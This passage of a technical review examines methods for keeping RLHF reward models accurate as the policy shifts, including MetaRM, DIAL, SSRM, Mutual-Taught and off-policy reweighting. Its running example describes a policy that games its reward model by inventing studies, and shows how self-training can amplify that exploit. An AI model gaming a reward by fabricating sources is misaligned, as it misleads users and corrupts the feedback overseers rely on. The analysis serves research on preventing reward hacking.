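The experiments used Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Anthropic's dialogue preferences and on summaries of Reddit posts. In each round, the team sampled answers from the latest policy, used MetaRM to train a reward model on the original human pairs, and ran PPO against it. The samples in round one came from the SFT model, so there was no shift to correct yet. Human judges then compared the policy's answers with the SFT model's on 100 prompts. The table gives wins and losses, and the remaining prompts were ties.

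| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogue | 48–20 | 63–9 | 72–6 | 68–5 | |
| Helpful dialogue | 44–17 | 65–8 | 69–2 | 65–12 | |
| Summaries | 54–30 | 57–31 | 63–22 | 77–16 | 69–19 |

GPT-4, acting as a second judge, put the best round in the same place for every task. The gain of 23 to 25 wins from round one to the best round is too large to be sampling error. The last-round drops of 4, 4 and 8 points are less certain, because at 100 prompts the difference between two win rates near 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 points. Each series also stops one round after its peak, so the last round is lower partly because of where the team stopped.

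The team then compared its best round with ordinary PPO. Human judges preferred MetaRM by 58 to 18 on harmlessness, 67 to 5 on helpfulness and 54 to 27 on summaries. But MetaRM had three or four rounds of training, and ordinary PPO apparently had one. The comparison lacks a policy trained for the same number of rounds against a reward model that never sees the samples, so some or all of the gain could come from the additional PPO.

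A sensitivity test raises the same doubt. Dou and colleagues varied *η*, the size of the spreading step, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, and the average results barely changed. On harmlessness, as judged by GPT-4, the method had 68.3 wins over the SFT model instead of 69. They present this as stability, but the results would also barely change if the spreading step contributed little. A run with *η* set to zero would have distinguished the two explanations.

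The team also tested MetaRM on prompts from datasets other than the one that supplied the human-labeled pairs. The resulting policy beat ordinary PPO by 39 to 18 on helpfulness and by 40 to 26 on harmlessness, with the rest tied. Both margins were smaller than in the main comparison.

The method also did not remove overoptimization, and it cannot detect when to stop. In round four of the dialogue task, the reward model's score kept rising while perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds the text, began to fluctuate. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the reward might no longer be reliable. *MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the later paper, lists as a limitation that GPT-4 or human judges still have to find the point where quality peaks.

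### Contrastive learning on the human pairs

Wang and colleagues tried another addition to the reward model's training in the same report, a contrastive loss of the general kind that Lang and colleagues tested in RLP-UML. The best version used SimCSE, a technique for learning representations of sentences. It passes the same text through the network twice, each time with a different random 5% of the network's units switched off (a procedure called dropout). For answer *i* the loss is

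$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\, h_i')/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,\, h_j')/\tau}}$$

where *h_i* and *h_i′* are the two representations of the answer, sim is their cosine similarity, *τ* is a constant, and the sum runs over the answers in the batch. The loss falls when an answer's two copies resemble each other more than they resemble other answers. The team added it to the preference loss with a weight of 1.

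Policies trained against this reward model did slightly better than the baseline when GPT-4 judged them, and PPO training was more stable. However, the reward model was trained on text from the human preference data, so the experiment doesn't show whether contrastive learning helps a reward model keep up with a changing policy.

The loss needs no labels and could also run on policy samples. It would suit them better than RLP-UML's multi-view loss, which treats two different answers to a prompt as two views of the same thing. Two dropout copies of one answer have the same quality, so the reward model can discard any differences between them without losing information about quality.

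### DIAL: making old and new answers look alike

The workshop paper *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduces Domain Invariant Alignment for Language (DIAL). DIAL is designed to transfer preferences from labeled data (the source) to unlabeled data (the target). Most of the paper's experiments transfer preferences between languages or text types, but one uses the current policy's answers as the target.

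The reward model has two heads on a shared language model, and both take the same embedding as input. The usual reward head produces the score and is trained on the human pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The other head, a small network called the critic, learns to tell labelled answers from policy samples, similar to the discriminator in adversarial imitation learning.

The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. If each embedding were a single number, with every labelled answer at 0 and every policy sample at 3, the Wasserstein distance would be 3. The KL divergence would be infinite because the distributions don't overlap, which is why Wu and Choudhury avoid it.

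Nobody can compute this distance directly for embeddings with thousands of coordinates. A mathematical identity turns it into a search over functions. Among all functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance, the Wasserstein distance is the largest possible gap between the average value on one distribution and the average value on the other. The critic *d* is a network trained to find such a function:

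$$\min_\theta \max_\psi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}\big[d_{\theta,\psi}(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[d_{\theta,\psi}(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\|\nabla d_{\theta,\psi}\| - 1)^2\big]$$

The critic's parameters *ψ* maximize this expression. The last term is a gradient penalty that keeps the critic's slope close to 1. Without it, the critic could make the gap arbitrarily large. Training then freezes the critic and updates the language model's parameters *θ* to shrink the gap between the two averages. In the example, this might move the policy samples from 3 to 1, cutting the distance to 1. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps preferred and rejected human answers apart in the same embedding. If both succeed, the reward head can score policy samples with the rule it learned on labelled answers.

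Wu and Choudhury support this with a bound on the reward model's error. If *ε_S* and *ε_T* are its average probabilities of disagreeing with the true preference on the source and the target, and its score changes by at most *K* per unit of distance, then

$$\varepsilon_T \le \varepsilon_S + \tfrac{K}{2}\, W_1(\text{source}, \text{target})$$

where *W₁* is the Wasserstein distance. In the theorem, *W₁* is the distance between the answers themselves, which no training can change. DIAL shrinks the distance between their embeddings. The bound carries over to embeddings only if they keep everything that bears on an answer's quality, and nothing in the matching loss ensures that.

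### How much agreement DIAL recovered

Unlike the policy experiment, the transfer experiments measure how often the reward model ranks target answers correctly. The first three rows below give accuracy on preference pairs. The last row gives rank correlation with human grades, where 1 means the same order. In the first two rows, the last column averages rounded results from the separate tasks.

| Source and target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
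|---|---|---|---|
| English Reddit answers to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.66 |
| Formally rewritten Reddit answers to the originals | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.73 |
| Ten labelled safety examples to the full dataset | 0.845 | 0.920 | 1.00 |
| Fragments of student arguments to whole essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

In the language test, DIAL closed the whole gap to a reward model trained on target labels. It closed about half the gap in the next two tests and about a seventh in the essay test. The language test was the most favorable case because the foreign-language answers were translations of the English dataset, so every target answer had a source counterpart of the same quality. Policy training is probably closer to the essay test, since the policy's answers grow longer and change in quality.

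Unlabeled target text can help without any matching. In *GRAM* (2025), a reward model reached 74.7% accuracy on summarization when its pre-training included unlabeled data from that domain, and 67.4% when it didn't. Wu and Choudhury tried a simpler version, training the network to predict the next word of the target text, which gave no overall gain on the foreign-language answers. Neither experiment used policy samples.

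### Adapting the reward model during PPO

For the policy experiment, Wu and Choudhury trained an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on 227 prompts from XSTest. This dataset checks whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. The true reward was whether the policy correctly complied or refused. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters judged whether the policy had complied or refused, and the dataset's categories determined which was correct.

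Both arms began with a reward model trained on the preference pairs. In the baseline it stayed frozen. In the DIAL arm, which ran for 20 epochs, the policy wrote one answer to each training prompt after each epoch, and the reward model adapted to those answers before the next. The DIAL arm also needed its learning rates halved every five epochs to keep training stable, but the same schedule did not help the baseline.

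Averaged over three seeds, the true reward rose faster with DIAL, and the DIAL policies also did better on held-out prompts. Wu and Choudhury show these results only as curves, without figures for the gain. They didn't measure how well the reward model agreed with the true reward on policy samples, so the experiment suggests that DIAL speeds up learning but doesn't show that the adaptation made the reward model more accurate.

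The comparison is also confounded because DIAL kept training on the human pairs after every epoch, while the baseline's reward model was no longer trained. A third arm that continued training on the human pairs without the matching loss would have shown how much the policy samples contributed. The task also favors DIAL. Refusals are easy to recognize in both old and new answers, so matching the two sets is unlikely to erase the difference between refusing and complying. A policy that complied with a harmless request but filled the answer with padding or invented facts would still earn full marks.

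A brief search found no independent test of either method from 2025 or 2026. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses the name MetaRM for what appears to be a different method, which trains a reward model alongside the policy and combines it with an outcome-based reward. Its results are still relevant to how quickly a reward model should be updated. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, updating the reward model during training gave a score of 0.555, against 0.549 with one trained beforehand and not updated. Updating it more aggressively gave 0.541, lower than either.

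### How each method goes wrong

MetaRM and the multi-view loss of RLP-UML both use several answers from the current policy to one prompt, but MetaRM widens the differences between the answers' scores, while the multi-view loss shrinks the differences between their representations. Both teams reported better policies, which may be partly due to something the methods share, such as another round of PPO against a newly trained reward model. DIAL contrasts less sharply with MetaRM because it removes differences between the labelled set and the policy's set and can leave differences within each set unchanged.

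Suppose a policy has learned to invent studies because the reward model gives higher scores to answers that look well sourced. Asked whether vitamin C prevents colds, it writes an honest answer that scores 1.0 and one with an invented study that scores 1.1. The difference loss depends only on the absolute gap between the scores, so it rises whenever they move apart, whichever answer scores higher. If MetaRM widens the gap to 0.3, then at β = 0.1 the optimal policy boosts the answer with the invented study, relative to the honest one, by a factor of 20 instead of 2.7.

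Widening the gap between two answers' scores helps only if the reward model already ranks them correctly. In Lang and colleagues' experiment, the old reward model ranked 56% of pairs from the trained policy correctly, so widening every gap would have made the scores worse on the other 44%. The risk is greater because σ is steepest where two scores are nearly equal, so MetaRM pushes hardest on the pairs whose order is least certain. The human-labeled pairs can prevent a harmful change only if they include similar cases, and answers from the SFT model may contain no invented studies.

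In DIAL, if 2% of the labelled answers cite a study and 70% of the same policy's samples do, the critic can separate the two sets by citations alone. The easiest way for the language model to prevent this is to drop the citation feature from the embedding. The honest answer and the one with the invented study then get the same score, instead of 1.0 and 1.1. This is an improvement because the exploit no longer earns a bonus, but the reward model can no longer mark it down either, so only the KL penalty still discourages it.

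Matching can also misplace whole groups of answers. Preference pairs contain equal numbers of preferred and rejected answers. If the embedding separates them perfectly and DIAL makes the policy samples indistinguishable from the labelled set, half of the policy samples must be embedded among the preferred answers, whatever their quality. If 90 of 100 samples are bad according to the gold reward, at least 40 of the 50 embedded among the preferred answers are bad.

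Wu and Choudhury describe a related failure on a toy task in which the model picks the odd one out from a list of foods. DIAL generally helped, raising average accuracy on new food categories from 0.318 to 0.559, where guessing gives 0.2. But it can fail when the labeled lists contain fruit with one vegetable and the unlabeled lists contain vegetables with one fruit. The reward model can then align the two sets and still learn the rule "not fruit", which is right on every labeled list and wrong on every unlabeled one. Wu and Choudhury suggest using more varied target data. That is hard when the target data come from a policy in training, because the policy determines what the samples contain, and its answers tend to become less varied as training goes on.

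## Self-training: labels from the reward model and from the policy's progress

MetaRM and DIAL leave policy samples unlabeled, whereas in self-training the reward model labels them and then learns from those labels. The reward model first learns from human comparisons, then predicts the better answer in new pairs. The developer keeps the predictions with the highest probability and trains the model on them as if they were human labels. RLP-SPG takes its preferred answers from the largest cluster of samples, while the methods in this section choose them by the reward model's own ranking or by the order of the policies in training.

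Semi-supervised reward modeling (SSRM, September 2024) uses the reward model's own ranking of unlabelled answers as new training labels. This recovered most of the benefit of the human labels it replaced, but only on answers from the same datasets as the labelled ones. Mutual-Taught (June 2025) assumes that an updated policy writes better answers than its predecessor, and labels the answers accordingly. It produced better policies than training against a frozen reward model, but its assumption fails once further training makes the policy worse.

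### The SSRM loop

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, use a reward model that reads the prompt and both answers together and returns the probability that the first is better. Training has four steps:

1. Train the model on the human-labelled pairs.
2. Have it rank every unlabeled pair. The pseudo-label is hard, meaning that it records only which answer won, so probabilities of 0.81 and 0.99 produce the same label.
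3. Keep the pairs where the winning answer's probability is at least 0.8.
4. Train again on the human pairs plus the kept pairs, then go back to step 2.

Each round relabels the whole unlabeled pool, so a pseudo-label from round one can flip or be dropped in round two. Each round also restarts from the original language model, because more than one pass over the same data tends to cause overfitting.

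Without step 3, according to He and colleagues, the final model would perform exactly like the initial one. The gradient of the loss shows why. Let *Δ* be the log-odds that the first answer is better, *p* the corresponding probability, and *t* the label, which is 1 if the first answer won and 0 if it lost. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta} = p - t$$

If the label *t* were the model's own probability *p* that the first answer is better, training would change nothing. With a hard label, a pair at *p* = 0.6 gets *t* = 1, so training pushes *p* upward, but the model already ranked the first answer higher. Every pseudo-label matches the model's initial ranking, so none of them identifies an error to correct.

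The threshold keeps pairs that the model ranks with 0.95 confidence and drops pairs at 0.55, so the features that decide the clear cases gain influence over the doubtful ones. This helps if the model is right about the clear cases and the same features matter in the doubtful ones. The argument isn't exact for a neural network, where training on one pair also shifts the scores of others, but it is consistent with the small gain that Lang and colleagues got from retraining a reward model on its own rankings with no threshold.

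### How many human labels SSRM replaced

He et al. combined eight public preference datasets into about 700,000 pairs and hid most of the labels. They used a quarter of the labels to train Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma and a sixteenth to train Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. For PairRM, a ready-made reward model with 0.4 billion parameters, they used no new human labels, only 990,000 unlabeled pairs from another dataset. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over its four categories. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with one better and one worse answer.

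| Model | Human labels used | Before self-training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 175,000 | 52.4 | 55.3 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43,750 | 68.8 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| PairRM 0.4B | none new | 58.0 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | |

Self-training closed about three quarters of the gap to full supervision for Gemma and almost nine tenths for Llama. With 175,000 human labels and no self-training, Llama reached 83.7, so three rounds of pseudo-labels helped about as much as 131,000 additional human labels. The share of Llama's unlabeled pool that passed the threshold grew from 8% in round one to 47% in round three.

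A growing share is an improvement only if the model's confidence is justified. A well-calibrated model, for example, is right on 80% of the pairs it ranks with 80% probability. After the initial training, Gemma was underconfident in the middle of the probability range. After three rounds, its calibration curve was much closer to the ideal, particularly at high probabilities.

He and colleagues also tested how self-training affects a policy trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses preference pairs to raise the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. They had Gemma label the pairs before and after self-training, and trained a fresh 2-billion-parameter policy on each set. GPT-4 scored the policies on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. The policy trained on the earlier labels scored 1.76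 out of 10, and the one trained on the later labels scored 2.29. The untrained policy scored 1.41.

The unlabeled answers came from the same public datasets as the labeled ones, not from a policy in training, so the experiment shows that self-training reduces the need for labels when the new answers are of the same kind as the labeled ones. He and colleagues suggest that SSRM would also help when the policy generates the answers, but they didn't test this.

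Even in this favorable setting, self-training did not remove a bias toward longer, more elaborate answers. In RewardBench's ordinary chat category the better answer tends to be the longer one, and in the hard chat category it tends to be the simpler one. Gemma scored 36% on hard chat both before self-training and after three rounds, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Training on all the human labels gave 37.5%, so the bias was in the data too. PairRM fell from 53% to 43% on hard chat while its overall average rose by 12 points.

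### A threshold of 0.8 and an exploit at 0.95

He et al. acknowledge that a weak initial model could produce bad pseudo-labels and spread its errors through later rounds, but they say the confidence threshold substantially mitigates this. The threshold removes errors that the model is unsure about, but reward exploits are different because, by definition, the reward model scores them high.

Suppose the policy from the previous section, which invents studies, writes 1,000 pairs of answers, and in 100 of them one answer cites an invented study while the other is honest. In each of these 100 pairs, the reward model gives the answer with the invented study a 95% chance of being better, a score gap of log 19, or 2.94. Among the other 900 pairs, 300 pass the 0.8 threshold, and 90% of those pseudo-labels are right.

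The new training data then contains 400 pseudo-labelled pairs, and the labels are wrong on 30 ordinary pairs and all 100 exploit pairs. Exploit pairs are 25% of the pseudo-labelled data, up from 10% of the samples. A stricter threshold would make this worse. If only 150 ordinary pairs but all 100 exploit pairs pass at 0.9, the exploit's share rises to 40%.

Retraining then pushes the reward model further in the wrong direction. If its confidence in the invented study rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the score gap grows from 2.94 to 4.60, and the policy has a stronger incentive to invent studies. By the gradient formula, the pseudo-label pushes on this pair with a weight of only 0.05, while a human label favoring the honest answer would push the other way with a weight of 0.95, nineteen times as much. The threshold therefore accepts the mistakes that human labels would correct most strongly.

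Good calibration doesn't prevent this. A reward model can be right on 95% of the pairs it ranks with 0.95 confidence, and a policy trained against it will still learn to write the kinds of answers it gets wrong. The calibration that He and colleagues measured could hold on their datasets but fail after a few thousand steps of reinforcement learning.

A second filter, on uncertainty, catches some wrong labels that have high confidence. *LEASE* (2024), a method for learning from preferences over recorded behaviour, keeps only pseudo-labels with high confidence and low uncertainty. But according to the paper, such filtering can narrow the training data and hurt the reward model. Labels that favour an exploit shared by several reward models would also pass both filters.

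### How Mutual-Taught builds its pairs

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses answers from the policy being trained. Its method follows the structure of expectation-maximization (EM), a statistical procedure that alternates between estimating a hidden quantity from the current model and refitting the model to that estimate. Here the hidden quantity is the ideal policy, whose answers people would like best.

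The policy step treats the current policy as an estimate of that ideal and improves it. The policy writes five answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. The preferred answer is the shortest one with an above-average score, and the rejected answer has the lowest score. Choosing the shortest is meant to keep answers from growing longer. DPO then trains the policy on these pairs.

The reward-model step takes a separate set of prompts and draws one answer from the updated policy and one from its predecessor. Both the training objective and the published algorithm always label the updated policy's answer as preferred, without comparing the two answers. Shi and colleagues justify this rule by noting that the new policy has just been trained to score well under the reward model. Adv-RM, by contrast, trains the reward model with policy samples as the rejected answers.

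A filter then removes the pairs that the old reward model rejects strongly. If *r* is the old reward model's score, *y_t* the new answer and *y_{t−1}* the earlier one, a pair is dropped when

$$r(y_t) - r(y_{t-1}) \le -\epsilon$$

where *ε* is the standard deviation of the earlier policy's scores. Suppose *ε* is 1. A pair in which the new answer scores 2.9 points higher because of an invented study stays. If the new answer scores 0.5 points lower, the pair also stays, and if it scores 1.5 points lower, the pair goes. Only the pair at −0.5 contradicts the old reward model's ranking, so only pairs like it can teach the model to reverse a judgement. Shi and colleagues keep them for this reason.

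Mutual-Taught restarts the reward model from its original version at each update. The training data also includes pairs from the first policy step, which the original reward model labeled, so the method combines labels from the policy's progress with ordinary self-training.

The paper's proof that each step improves the result assumes that the pseudo-labels are unbiased, which is the point in question. The paper claims to maximize the average score of ideal answers, but that average would rise by 100 if the reward model simply added 100 to every score. EM therefore serves mainly as an analogy here and doesn't guarantee improvement.

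### Better policies, and a reward model that improved on reasoning

The experiments started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a strong open reward model of the same size. About 60,000 prompts were split into three parts, for a first policy update, a reward-model update and a second policy update. The table compares the result with iterative DPO, which used all the prompts for three policy updates with a frozen reward model. The figures are win rates against GPT-4 models, judged by GPT-4, and the length-controlled column corrects statistically for the judge's preference for longer answers.

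| Policy | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 23.1 | 23.1 | 20.6 |
| Frozen reward model, 1 update | 33.6 | 33.8 | 30.3 |
| Frozen reward model, 3 updates | 47.2 | 48.7 | 34.7 |
| Mutual-Taught, 1 update | 38.4 | 37.3 | 33.9 |
| Mutual-Taught, 2 updates | 54.1 | 55.9 | 38.4 |

Mutual-Taught's final lead is 6.9 points on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, almost three standard errors, and 3.7 points on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, just over one. It was already 4.8 points ahead on AlpacaEval after one policy update, before the reward model had changed, so some of the gain did not come from updating the reward model. Mutual-Taught chooses the best of several checkpoints from each policy update, which probably accounts for much of this early lead.

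Another comparison isolates the effect of the labels better. When Shi and colleagues updated the reward model only on pairs it had labelled itself, the policy lost 6.3 points on AlpacaEval, which put it at about the level of the frozen baseline. The policy lost less when they used only the pairs that compare new and old policies. In this experiment at least, the reward model's own labels added little, and the useful information came from comparing policies.

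On RewardBench, the reward model's average rose from 84.7 to 87.0. All of the gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 86.4 to 95.7, while the changes in the other three categories canceled out. RewardBench's answers don't come from the policy, so Shi and colleagues also ran a test closer to gold agreement on policy samples. The trained policy wrote answers to 2,000 new prompts, the old and updated reward models each picked the best answer to each prompt, and GPT-4 compared the picks. GPT-4 favored the updated model's picks, by a larger margin after each update. The updated reward model also helped a different policy, Mistral 7B, which reached 46.8% on AlpacaEval when trained with it and 42.0% when trained with the original reward model.

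### When the later policy is worse

The rule that newer answers are better holds only while training still improves the gold reward. Gao and colleagues' curve for the gold score, R(d) = d(a − b log d), illustrates how quickly this can change. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, chosen for illustration, policies at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 from the starting point have gold scores of 1.00, 1.31, 1.35 and 1.23. If individual answers vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1, the newer answer has the higher gold score in 59% of pairs after the first of these three updates, 51% after the second and 46% after the third.

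Labels that are right 59% of the time can still teach a reward model something, because random errors tend to cancel out. But the reward model learns whatever separates new answers from old ones, including habits that have nothing to do with quality. If 20% of the old policy's answers and 50% of the new policy's answers cite invented studies, then 40% of pairs (0.5 × 0.8) have an invented study only in the new answer and 10% (0.5 × 0.2) only in the old one. When only one answer cites an invented study, the pseudo-labels favor that answer four times out of five. An exploit can enter the labels this way without a high-confidence score, as long as it becomes more common as the policy trains.

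Shi and colleagues guard against the policy getting worse. For each saved version of the new policy, they compute how often the reward model scores its answers above the old policy's on 2,000 fixed prompts. They keep the version with the highest share and stop training if that share is below 60%. However, this check uses the same reward model that the policy was just trained to score well on.

In one test, the policy received four smaller updates. The reward model preferred each new policy to the one before it in 63.5%, 67.3%, 65.1% and 57.7% of comparisons. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 34.7 to 41.0 to 44.9, then fell to 40.3. The rule, with its 60% threshold, stopped training at the right moment, but the reward model still favored the fourth policy over the third, even though the fourth's win rate was 4.6 points lower. Without the rule, the next batch of pairs would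 have marked the worse policy's answers as preferred. The threshold was set after the first update's result was known, so the test shows that such a cutoff can work but not that developers could pick it in advance.

A policy can also improve on average while getting worse at particular tasks. After Mutual-Taught, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.2% to 70.7%. The older policy is therefore right more often on problems that only one of the two policies solves, yet the rule would still label the newer policy's answer as better. Iterative DPO caused a similar drop, so the decline is not specific to Mutual-Taught. Yet the updated reward model's largest gain on RewardBench was in reasoning. Shi and colleagues attribute that gain to the policy's initial strength in reasoning, but this doesn't explain why the policy got worse at mathematics.

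### Drift over several rounds

Self-rewarding language models extend self-training by using a single model as both policy and judge. The model writes several answers, scores them, trains on the resulting pairs and repeats. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran three iterations of this method with an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B and compared it with their own variant, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR).

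| Iteration | Self-rewarding, raw win rate | Self-rewarding, length-controlled | Average length (characters) | SCIR, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16.1 | 23.5 | 1,549 | 22.1 |
| 1 | 26.1 | 26.7 | 1,916 | 28.8 |
| 2 | 27.2 | 24.8 | 2,446 | 34.8 |
| 3 | 28.4 | 24.0 | 2,871 | 35.0 |

The self-rewarding model's raw win rate rose with each iteration, while its length-controlled win rate fell after the first. That fall is within sampling error, but answers became 50% longer between the first and third iterations. Most of the apparent progress after the first iteration probably came from longer answers.

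The labels were also poor. A DPO-trained policy contains a second, implicit reward model, which scores an answer by how much more probable training has made it. In a run with base Mistral 7B, Zhou and colleagues found that the implicit reward model and the judge disagreed on about half of the new pairs in every iteration, as would be expected by chance. SCIR trains the two to agree, uses only the pairs on which they do, and penalizes length. Its length-controlled win rate kept rising, and its answers stopped getting longer after the first iteration. But agreement between two reward models inside one network is weak evidence that a label is correct when both learned from the same training data.

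Self-training held up better in *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2025), which added three rounds of pseudo-labels to a reward model already trained on a million labelled pairs. In each round, the model labelled 750,000 pairs from Stack Exchange, writing out its reasoning before each verdict and taking a majority vote over several attempts. The team then trained on the 500,000 pairs with the highest confidence. Keeping 300,000 or 700,000 gave lower accuracy, and the team attributes the lower result at 700,000 to noise from low-confidence labels.

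When policies were trained against GRAM-R² with PPO, their scores from a gold reward model trained on AlpacaFarm's preferences kept rising, while the scores for the baselines began to fall early in training. This is encouraging, but the unlabeled answers weren't policy samples, and the reward model stayed frozen during PPO. Most of the gain on the benchmark RM-Bench also seems to come from the written reasoning, since a version trained on bare pseudo-labels reached 80.4%, compared with 79.2% for a model trained on human labels alone and 85.7% for the full method.

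More recent work treats instability as the main problem. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *ConsistRM* that self-training signals depend so closely on the model itself that it easily overfits to noisy pseudo-labels. Their reward model judges each pair eight times and averages the votes on a scale from −1 for the first answer to +1 for the second. It then adds the average of its pseudo-labels from earlier rounds. If the current average is −0.2 and the past average is 0.5, the sum is 0.3 and the second answer wins. If the sum is zero, the pair earns no reward.

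With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 70.9 to 73.5, compared with 71.7 for plain majority voting and 72.5 for reinforcement learning on labelled data. Plain voting lowered accuracy on one benchmark, RMB, from 78.8 to 74.2. Averaging over past rounds smooths out labels that flip back and forth, but it doesn't correct an error that the model makes every time, because each round adds another vote for it.

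*PerSPL* (2026), a method for learning individual users' preferences, replaces all the pseudo-labels after each round and restarts the reward model from random weights. It also fits a calibrator, a function that converts scores into confidence, only to human-labelled pairs. If the reward model is overconfident on those pairs, the calibrator lowers its confidence on the unlabelled ones too, and fewer bad labels pass the threshold. But if the human-labelled pairs contain no invented studies, the calibrator can't detect the reward model's errors about them.

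## Reweighting the old human labels toward the current policy

Self-training gives the reward model new pairs whose labels may be wrong. Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), introduced by Ackermann and colleagues in July 2025, instead refits the reward model on only the original labelled pairs, giving more weight to those the current policy is more likely to write. OCRM policies beat ordinary PPO in every setting the team tried. However, the weights in the language-model experiments were so close to equal that they may have contributed little, and about two thirds of the gain in the main ablation came from a change to the KL penalty.

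### Importance weighting

Importance weighting estimates an average over one distribution from samples of another. Suppose 10% of the SFT model's answers contain a bulleted list, and 40% of the current policy's answers do. A labelled answer with a list gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4, and one without gets 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. Lists then make up 40% of the weighted data, as they do in the policy's own answers. In general, the weight is the answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. For any loss ℓ,

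$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ell(y)\right] = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y)\, \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y)}\, \ell(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y)}\, \ell(y)\right]$$

The average on the left needs samples from the current policy, and the one on the right needs only the SFT model's.

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a person's choice. Its probability under the current policy is the product of four factors: the probability of the prompt, of each answer, and of the choice. The prompts come from the same collection whichever model answers them, and a person judges the text without knowing which model wrote it. The first and last factors are therefore the same for both models and cancel, which leaves a product of two ratios:

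$$w(x, y^+, y^-) = \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y^+ \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

In the list example, a pair of lists weighs 16, a pair with one list weighs 2.67, and a pair with none weighs 0.44. These pairs make up 1%, 18% and 81% of the SFT model's data. After weighting they make up 16%, 48% and 36%, which is the mix the current policy would produce. To compute the weights, the developer runs each labelled answer through the SFT model and the current policy and records the probability each gives it.

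According to *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026), training with a KL penalty tilts the SFT model's distribution exponentially toward answers with high scores, so an answer's weight grows with its score from the old reward model. The refit therefore gives the most weight to the labelled answers that the old reward model scored highest, including any that people rejected. Self-training tends to mislabel pairs that contain an overrated answer, whereas reweighting keeps the person's label and gives it more weight.

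### Why the best fit depends on the policy

With unlimited data, a reward model that could reproduce human judgement on every possible answer would not need reweighted labels, because the same perfect fit would be best for any mix of answers. Ackermann and colleagues assume that no setting of the network's parameters can do this, a condition statisticians call misspecification.

In a toy example, people like longer answers up to 100 words and dislike every word after that, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed number of points per word. The SFT model writes between 20 and 120 words, so the longer answer wins in most pairs, and the best fit adds points for each word. The policy then learns to write 150 words or more, where the shorter answer always wins and the best fit would subtract points. More labels on the SFT model's answers would only give a more precise estimate of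 the same positive points per word. Giving a large weight to the few labelled pairs in which both answers exceed 100 words would make the reward model subtract points instead. It would then be wrong about 50-word answers, but the policy no longer writes those.

To put this formally, let *θ°* be the parameters with the lowest expected preference loss on the SFT model's pairs, and *θ\** those with the lowest expected loss on the current policy's pairs. By definition,

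$$L_{\pi}(\theta^\circ) \ge L_{\pi}(\theta^*)$$

and the two sides are generally equal only before the policy has moved. Ordinary RLHF approaches *θ°* as the number of labels grows, so even unlimited labels leave it with the wrong reward model for the current policy. The weighted fit approaches *θ\** instead. Ackermann and colleagues don't claim that this makes the whole of RLHF converge to the best policy, only that it removes one cause of failure.

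They also bound the error of the weighted fit *θ̃* on a finite number of pairs *N*. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$L_\pi(\tilde\theta) - L_\pi(\theta^*) \le 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

Here *C* is the largest possible loss on a pair, and 𝔑<sub>N</sub>, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well reward models of this type could fit random labels on *N* pairs. The largest weight, *W*, multiplies both terms. If *W* doubles, the developer needs four times as many labels to keep the second term the same.

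With the 278,496 pairs in the experiments, δ = 0.05 and *C* = 1, the second term is about 0.005 times *W*. At *W* = 135 it reaches 0.69, the loss of a reward model that gives every answer the same score, so the bound is no longer useful.

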